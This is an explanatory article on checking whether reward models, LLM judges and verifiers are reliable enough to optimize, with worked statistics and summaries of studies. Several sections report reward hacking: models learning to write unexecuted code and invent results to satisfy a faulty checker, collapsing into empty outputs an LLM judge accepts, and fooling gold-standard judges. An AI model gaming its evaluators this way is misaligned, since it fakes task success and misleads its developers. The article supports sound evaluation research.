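# Checking whether an evaluation signal is reliable enough to optimize

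## Evaluation signals, their errors, and what a check must decide

An evaluation signal is any score that developers use to rank an AI system's outputs, or whole systems, and then to improve them. It stands in for the true objective, which is whatever people want from the system, such as correct answers or safe behaviour. Developers know the true objective only through trusted labels, which are judgements they treat as correct when checking a signal, usually from a careful human or an exact test. Trusted labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a project may have only a few dozen, while the signal can score millions of outputs for little money. Raising the score improves the system as long as the true objective rises with it. When the true objective stops rising, further optimization can leave the system no better or make it worse, so developers want to know how reliable a signal is before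 they optimize it.

### From labels to an objective

One common signal is the reward model, a model that gives an output a numerical score after training on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and fit it so that preferred responses get higher numbers. The usual statistical link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

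$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ the reward. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. The formula uses only reward differences, so a single reward, such as 3.2, can't be interpreted on its own.

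An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade one output or compare two. It does not need training on comparisons, but checking whether its grades are right still requires labels.

Verifiers test an output against a reference or a specification. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides them into three types: answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key; execution-based checkers, which run a program or a proof; and model-based verifiers, which use a language model to make the comparison. All three types make mistakes. A string-matching checker can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, some faulty programs pass unit tests, and attackers have got LLM judges to approve a response containing only a colon.

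The simplest signal is accuracy on a small labelled validation set. This accuracy can be misleading even if every label is right, because a few dozen items can be easier or harder than the task as a whole.

Developers then optimize the signal in one of several ways. In reinforcement learning, the system generates responses, the signal scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the system may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Best-of-n selection draws n responses, scores each and returns the top one, without changing the model. Prompt search tries many wordings of an instruction, measures each on the validation set and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

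### Random and systematic error

A signal can err by accepting a bad output (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). For optimization, it matters even more whether the error follows a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Random errors average out over many items. A systematic error depends on some other property of the question or output, such as its format or a keyword, so it consistently favours the same kind of output. A system can learn to produce a keyword that the signal wrongly rewards, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

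Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to add long decimals, a task with an exact checker, and planted faults in that checker. Moderate random flipping of rewards slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Accuracy fell far more when the checker also accepted any response containing a chosen word, and the size of the drop depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the run with the exact checker reached 85.6% correct, the run with "Certainly" levelled off at 64.3%, and the run with "python" fell to 0.6%. The results differed because the model put "Certainly" in front of its ordinary arithmetic, whereas with "python" it learned to write code that was never executed and make up a result.

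Complete collapse could follow even from a very low false-positive rate at the start of training, which is a problem for anyone designing a check. The faults here were planted, on a single arithmetic task, but something similar happens with faults that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed against an LLM judge, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

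### Reliability and validity

An evaluation signal is reliable if it gives the same answer on repetition, and valid if that answer is right. A judge that always prefers the first of two responses is perfectly reliable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found milder forms of this bias in judges used in practice. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour the first position half the time. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Yet the share of wins that went to the first position was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from half, respectively. Repeating the same question can therefore expose random error, but not an error that recurs each time.

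*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) divides validity into two conditions. A judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it must change when a minimal edit does. As a group, judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first condition scored 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. Some of their apparent stability may therefore be insensitivity, since a verdict that never changes trivially meets the first condition.

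### Why high scores collect errors

Suppose a signal equals true quality plus an error. The outputs at the top of the ranking got there through high quality, through an error in their favour, or through some of each, so anyone who picks from the top picks favourable errors along with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the arithmetic for the case where the error $Z$ is independent of the true quality $X$. If both average zero, an output with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true quality of roughly

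$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the error varies as much as the quality does, an output that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The top-scoring output's measured score is therefore too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. True quality still rises with the score under this formula, but the experiments in the same paper recorded true reward falling while the signal rose (overoptimization). Well-behaved independent noise can't fully explain this.

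The problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark on monetary policy, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. The law is too strong if taken literally, and the paper's mathematics helps show when it holds. The paper models the signal as the goal plus a discrepancy, and studies the outputs whose signal exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises without limit.

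If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the expected goal rises in proportion to the threshold, even though the correlation between signal and goal among outputs above the threshold shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. In their strong case, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, and the largest errors tend to fall on the poorest outputs. The expected goal then falls to its minimum as the signal rises. The outcome therefore depends on the errors among the highest-ranked outputs, and a modest sample of labelled outputs will contain few of these.

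Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, generated several candidate actions with a robot-control model, scored each in a physics simulator with deliberate errors, and executed the top one. They then rescored the chosen action in the accurate simulator. On a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Choosing actions with the accurate simulator would have achieved 100% safe completion, compared with nearly zero with the faulty one.

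Khattar and colleagues chose that task, among several others, because it shows the effect clearly. Over all 60 test cases, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 with a faulty simulator still raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator.

### Good enough to report, too poor to optimize

People often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large pool of outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this correlation can reveal little about how well the judge picks among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, and its scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. Using those scores to pick the best of four responses to each prompt captured 21.0%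 of the gain that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Some prompts get low scores whatever the response, and the judge and the reference largely agree on which ones. That agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores to about two thirds of the pairs. The format was partly responsible, since direct comparison raised the captured gain from 21.1% to 61.2% on a separate set of matched pairs. Landesberg adds that overall correlation can be a good measure when the goal is only to compare whole models across many prompts.

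A signal that works for one kind of optimization doesn't necessarily work for another either. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes some that did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged when they guided reinforcement learning. It attributes the lag to a different starting model or to unfamiliar training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that the gain from training may not track accuracy alone but strongly tracks the variance of the rewards. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between scores, so a reward model that ranks outputs correctly but scores them almost equally gives it little to work with.

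Optimization also changes the outputs that the signal scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 17% from a stronger one. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, and direct measurements during training are scarce.

### Checks, gates and their decisions

A check is a procedure that uses evidence about a signal to assess how far developers can rely on it. The evidence may be trusted labels for some of the outputs, repeated scores for the same output, disagreement among several reward models, or results on items not used in earlier choices. A useful check must also account for the signal's intended use, since Landesberg's judge would pass for one purpose and fail for another. The result is an estimate, such as a rate of agreement, preferably with its uncertainty.

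A gate is the rule that turns this result into a decision. A false pass occurs when the gate accepts a signal that is too poor, and the damage is easy to miss because the score keeps rising. A false rejection occurs when the gate refuses a signal that was good enough, so the improvement from optimizing it is lost. In the robot study, a gate that banned every faulty simulator would have lost that small average gain in safe completion.

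After a check, developers can optimize as planned, optimize less, or not optimize at all. They can optimize less by drawing fewer candidates, penalizing distance from the starting model more heavily, or choosing at random among candidates with the odds tilted towards high scores. Khattar and colleagues tried the last of these with 75 candidates. It raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% under one type of simulator error, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% under another. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, and offers an algorithm that looks for it. The algorithm needs true rewards as well as the signal's scores, so developers still need trusted labels.

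Developers can also fall back on something that doesn't depend on the doubtful signal, such as the previous version of the system or a single unselected response, or they can collect more labels before deciding. It matters which problems they label. In one study of models that grade their own answers, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

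Suppose a developer wants to use an LLM judge to choose among sampled answers. The judge accepts or rejects each answer. The developer has 40 answers with trusted labels, 32 good and 8 bad, and runs the judge on all of them. It accepts 29 of the good answers and 2 of the bad ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Bad answers | 2 | 6 | 8 |
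| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

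## How accurate a signal must be for optimization to help

In this example, the judge's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of good answers it accepts, is 29/32, or 0.906. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of bad answers it accepts, is 2/8, or 0.25. Youden's J is the difference between the two rates:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 0.906 - 0.25 \approx 0.66$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often, and negative for a judge that favours bad answers. A judge can have high accuracy and a J of 0. Since 32 of these 40 answers are good, a judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, not far below the example judge's 87.5%. But an optimizer couldn't use its scores to improve the answers, because every answer would get the same score.

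With only 8 bad answers, 0.66 is a rough estimate. One more mistaken acceptance would have lowered it to 0.53.

### Why errors shrink the reward gap to J

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it, and suppose its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A good answer then earns TPR on average and a bad answer earns FPR. If $r^*$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the expected reward is

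$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

On average, this judge scores good answers J higher than bad ones, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The FPR term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the training algorithm compares answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, makes this comparison by sampling several responses to one prompt and subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes the above-average responses more likely. In the example, the judge's errors weaken the push towards good answers by about a third but don't change its direction.

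GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the gap becomes $J/\sigma$. If half the answers to a prompt are bad, the gap is 1.33 with this judge and 2 with a perfect one, so the ratio is again about two thirds. In general, the division adds another factor, and Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by $J$ is exact only without the division.

### What random errors do to training

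Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict how training will go. They consider one prompt at a time and follow $p$, the probability that the model gives a bad answer. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, bad answers die out. If it is 0, training drifts without improving anything, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors change the rate of learning but not its final result. At a J of 0.5, they expect training to need roughly twice as many steps.

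The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is zero at $p = 1$, where the model never answers the prompt correctly, so the model can't learn to answer it however good the judge is. The factor also makes progress fastest on prompts of medium difficulty.

The analysis assumes small training steps, fresh samples from the current model, and errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. The claim about the final result also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers usually do apply such a penalty, and $p$ then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A weaker signal generally leaves more bad answers at that point, so even purely random errors can lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches.

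To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems without a penalty. They treated the unit-test results as the truth and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
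|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted directions. The training software gave no reward to responses that ran past the length limit, which lowers J further and may also have contributed to the near-total collapse at −0.1. The runs stopped while accuracy was still rising, so the experiment doesn't show whether all positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy.

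The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the setting that ended with lower accuracy. In them, the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ when the judge never rejects a good answer, and only as $1/t$ when it sometimes does. The equation above explains the result better. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 for the judge that rejects most good answers and 0.68 for the judge that accepts most bad ones. Most answers to such a prompt are bad, so the second judge gives many undeserved rewards in each group. Two judges with the same J can therefore differ considerably in how fast a system learns from them.

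Other models follow the rule less closely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4. Another study used a fixed training budget and a penalty, and left out ratio clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move the model. Random flips lowered scores in that study by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

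Entirely random rewards, for which J = 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified a habit the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Either way, a rising test score during training doesn't prove that the signal is informative.

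### Errors that a system can learn to trigger

The "python" collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced conflicts more directly with the J rule. Their faulty checker still accepted every correct sum, so its TPR was always 1 and its J could fall to 0 but not below. Under the rule, accuracy could stall but not decline, yet it fell from about 20% to 0.6%.

The rule fails here because it assumes that all bad answers have the same chance of a reward. This checker rewarded every wrong answer containing "python" and no other wrong answers. At the start, ordinary arithmetic earned a reward only about one time in five, when the sum was right, while writing code earned one every time. Training therefore favoured code and the made-up results that came with it.

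Random errors did far less harm on the same task, even though they gave the checker a much lower J. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen3-1.7B still reached 82.2%, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker. The larger OLMo3-7B lost more when the checker rejected half of all correct answers, reaching 80.0% instead of 93.5%. These runs lasted 500 steps, so OLMo3-7B might have caught up with more training.

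Egashira and colleagues looked for something that would predict the damage in advance. They measured how often a phrase occurs in the starting model's responses, and whether responses containing it are better or worse than average by the exact checker. They call the second quantity the phrase's conditional advantage. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, each time with a checker that rewarded the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

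| Rewarded phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive advantage appear in sensible arithmetic. Rewarding them kept the model doing arithmetic but did not train it to be more accurate. "Let me verify" was rare and tended to accompany wrong answers, so it disappeared before it could do harm. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. At the start of that run, at most about a sixth of the wrong answers can have contained the phrase, so J was above 0.8. By J alone, this checker was better than the one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

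Reducing a checker's errors can make the trained model worse. When the checker accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, accuracy levelled off at 69.2% for the Qwen model and 54.3% for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues also tested half that range, keeping only the part above the correct answer or only the part below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate and raised J, but the models did worse, probably because training pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

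The damage also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python", and it learned normally with the same faulty checker that ruined the other models. The fault also did little harm when it occurred only half the time.

Systematic false negatives mostly did less harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, so J started close to 0. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Training was slow but eventually worked for both models. Checking J at the start would have rejected this signal and accepted the signal that rewards "reason step by".

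Using the exact checker for one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps.

### Faults in a real test suite

These experiments used planted faults, which may be easier to exploit than the ones in ordinary test suites. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that people train on. Each task has about three tests, and some incorrect programs pass them all. A separate project has written about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, doing five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang had already fixed the main analysis and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest difference that would count as harmless.

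On 292 held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained without them, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Both groups improved over the starting model. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but this had no visible effect on held-out performance.

The test suite had a comfortably positive J overall, but its errors were spread very unevenly, and on some tasks its signal was useless or worse. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In 11.9% of the groups that contained at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training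 on those groups reinforced only code that the extra tests reject.

The share of false positives stayed flat over the 400 training steps, and Zhang found no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the evidence was weak for one of them. The models already wrote most of the same wrong programs before training. The leaky suite probably did so much less damage because a bug that passes three weak tests on one task usually earns no reward on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every question.

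The leaky tasks may have reduced the models' ability, but this is less certain. The models trained with the extra tests were 1.6 points ahead on held-out tasks with leaky tests and 0.03 points ahead on the other tasks. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for most of the effect, and a second model family showed the opposite. All the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

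Zhang also examined all 2,821 false positives from the main runs and judged 47.6% of them to be actually wrong. The rest failed the extra tests because of defects in those tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits. A developer who treated the extra tests as trusted labels would have counted about twice as many rewarded bad programs as there were.

### Overoptimization against a reward model

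J applies to signals that accept or reject. A reward model gives a continuous score, and the damage depends on how far developers optimize against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the classic measurements. Because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements required, the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on them, and optimized against the smaller models while recording the gold reward.

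They measured the amount of optimization by how far the system's outputs had moved from those of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the distance $d$ is its square root. For best-of-n selection it follows directly from $n$:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Choosing from 10 responses gives a distance of about 1.2, and choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4. The gold reward, set to 0 at the start, followed two different curves:

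$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of optimization and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's flaws erode that benefit. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

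The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Some optimization therefore helps with any reward model that has a positive $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at about 1,400 responses. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at about 12 responses, and the peak is half as high. A developer with the second reward model would gain by choosing among 10 responses, but choosing among 1,400 would bring the gold reward back to its starting level.

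Distances aren't comparable between optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, and it overoptimized only at a greater distance. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward available at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

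Reward models of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The usual measure of prediction error, which is 0.693 for pure guessing, averaged 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the error only to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training on the same ones. The 2,000 figure is specific to this setup, which used GPT-3 models and an artificial labeller. It also applies to training a reward model, which takes far more labels than testing a finished one.

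The researchers suspected that two reward models with equal prediction error would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, measuring a reward model's prediction error beforehand would be enough to check how well it would withstand optimization.

Later work has repeated the basic finding with other kinds of signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based logic checker whose rewards diverged from true performance after about 250 steps, and a fine-tuned judge whose rewards diverged near step 450. In a third case, the reward came from a model that grades individual reasoning steps, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The smooth rise and fall is less general, since performance levelled off in training against the logic checker and Zhang's runs showed no decline.

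Using a stronger model as the true objective is also risky. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, systems trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the gold-standard judge. If the researchers had relied on that judge alone, they would have recorded the exploitation as improvement.

### What a check should require

Suppose a developer uses the judge from the 40-label example for selection instead of training, and draws answers until the judge accepts one. If 80% of the raw answers are good, as in the example, 94% of the accepted answers will be good. On harder questions, where only 10% of the raw answers are good, 29% of the accepted answers will be good, although J is still 0.66. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because the judge gives every accepted answer the same verdict. In the model of Rad and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning with this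 judge would eventually remove the bad answers even on the harder questions, provided the errors stayed random and there was no penalty.

This may be why published advice conflicts. Gupta and Joshi report that some researchers recommend prioritizing precision, the share of accepted answers that are good, while others recommend maximizing J. For repeated drawing, precision is what matters, and it depends on how hard the questions are.

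Accuracy measured before training is only a rough guide to whether optimizing a signal will help. In one study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained system worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Other studies don't fit a simple accuracy threshold. A verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on a fixed test added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. A checklist-based judge trained better systems than more accurate specialized reward models did.

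A check therefore can't rely on a single accuracy threshold. A J at or below 0 is a strong reason not to optimize, though the checker that rejected English was an exception. Above 0, the accuracy needed depends on whether the system can learn to trigger the signal's errors and how far the developer intends to optimize the signal. A check should estimate the two error rates separately, on the kind of questions where the signal will be used. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the errors change as the outputs do.

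It also helps to read the judge's errors, and the developer in the example can start with the two bad answers that the judge accepted. If both open with the same phrase, a J of 0.66 is a poor guide to what training would do. Even if they have nothing in common, two cases are too few to rule out a fault that the system could learn to exploit.

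## Comparing the signal with trusted labels

The error rates in the 40-label example came from the most basic check, comparing the signal with trusted labels. The developer draws a random sample of outputs from the system they plan to optimize, and a careful person or an exact test labels each one. The developer then scores the same outputs with the signal, using the prompt and settings planned for optimization, and compares the scores with the labels.

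If the developer picks outputs that look easy to label, the judge will probably do well on them too, and the measured agreement will be too high. Annotators who can see the judge's verdicts may shift their labels towards them. The sample must also exclude any outputs that the developer used to write or adjust the judge, because adjustments fit the judge to those particular labels and make its measured error on them too small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likens even informal adjustments, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording the prompt, to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant.

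### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the signal and the label give the same verdict. In the example, they agree on 29 good answers and 6 bad ones, which is 35 of 40, or 87.5%. A judge that accepted everything would still reach 80%, and raw agreement becomes more misleading as bad answers get rarer. If 95% of answers are good, a judge that accepts a random 95% of them agrees with the labels 90.5% of the time, although its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can be this uninformative at any agreement rate from 50% to just short of 100%.

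Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from a judge that accepts the same share of answers at random. The example judge accepts 77.5% of answers, so $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.775 + 0.2 \times 0.225 = 0.665$, and kappa is $0.21/0.335 \approx 0.63$. On a common scale, values of 0.61 and above count as "substantial agreement".

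Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad answers. On harder questions, where only 10% of answers are good, the example judge's kappa would fall to about 0.34 even with the same error rates and therefore the same Youden's J. So a low kappa can mean that the judge is poor, or just that the answers are mostly good or mostly bad.

For ratings and continuous scores, developers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the labels, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation, so a judge that gives every output one point too many can still have a perfect correlation. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the example, Pearson's correlation is also 0.63.

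Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The example has 32 × 8 = 256 pairs of one good and one bad answer. The judge orders 174 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly, and ties the other 76 by giving both answers the same verdict. Its pairwise accuracy is 68% if ties count as errors, 83% if they count as half correct, and 97% if they are excluded, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without the rule for ties. When ties count as half correct, pairwise accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$.

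| Measure | Example judge | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 87.5% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.63 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties count half | 83% | 50% |

These pairs combine answers to different questions. If a judge will choose among answers to the same question, the developer needs to test it on pairs of such answers, because Landesberg's judge looked much better when comparing answers to different questions than when comparing answers to the same one.

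### Agreement between people

Annotators also disagree with one another, so developers often compare a signal's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. A signal that matches annotators on 82% of items is respectable if annotators match each other at the same rate, but poor if they do so on 98% of items.

A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of items correctly on a yes/no task, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%.

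The comparison also depends on how the developer combines labels. A majority vote of three such annotators is right on about 97% of items. A judge as accurate as a single annotator agrees with that majority on about 88% of items, which looks better than the 82% agreement between two people. A fourth annotator would also agree with the majority on about 88% of items, so the fair comparison is between the judge and a person who took no part in the vote.

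Equal agreement rates can also result from different kinds of error. Two annotators might disagree on 18% of items because of random slips, while a judge disagrees with them equally often because it accepts long answers that are wrong. A system could learn to exploit the judge's errors but not the random slips. If the annotators and the judge share a preference, such as for confident wording, agreement will be high even where both are wrong.

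If people often disagree on the labels, the labels themselves may be unreliable. Arawjo recommends combining human and judge scores only for qualities on which people would reach at least substantial agreement, because statistical correction can't create a consensus where none exists.

### Agreement on which system is better

A judge can agree with the labels on most items and still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 and 5 others right, so its true score is 85. System B gets the same 80 and 15 others right, so its true score is 95. If the developer uses the judge's answers as the key, A scores 95 because it matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. B scores only 85 because it shares just 5 of the judge's errors.

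Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when the systems correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, but their rankings are still distorted. The researchers judged the ten leading models of mid-2024 with Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the models' order changed considerably.

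A judge that agrees with the labels on a share $r$ of a system's outputs can overrate or underrate that system by as much as $1-r$. If developers know only the agreement rate, they can be sure that the judge ranks two systems correctly only when the true gap between them exceeds $2(1-r)$, which is 25 percentage points at 87.5% agreement. To separate systems two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on both.

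A ranking can also be accurate despite low agreement with the trusted labels. In another test on MMLU, the judge gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet the ranking of the models stayed almost perfect. Random errors like these shrink the gap between every pair of systems by the same factor, so a large enough sample still gives the right order. Errors that differ between systems can distort the ranking. This can happen when a developer compares a system before and after optimization, because the outputs of the two versions may differ in ways that affect the judge.

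### Correcting the judge's average

With trusted labels, a developer can also correct the judge's average score. In the example, the judge accepted 31 of the labelled answers when 32 were good, so it slightly underrates the system. If it accepts 780 of 1,000 further answers without labels, the share of good answers is probably slightly above 78%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the judge's average error on the labelled items to its average on the unlabelled ones:

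$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), $s$ is the trusted label, $N$ is the number of unlabelled items and $n$ the number of labelled ones. The estimate is 0.78 + 0.025, or 80.5%. It is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample from the same pool. Its variance is

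$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - \tilde s)}{n}$$

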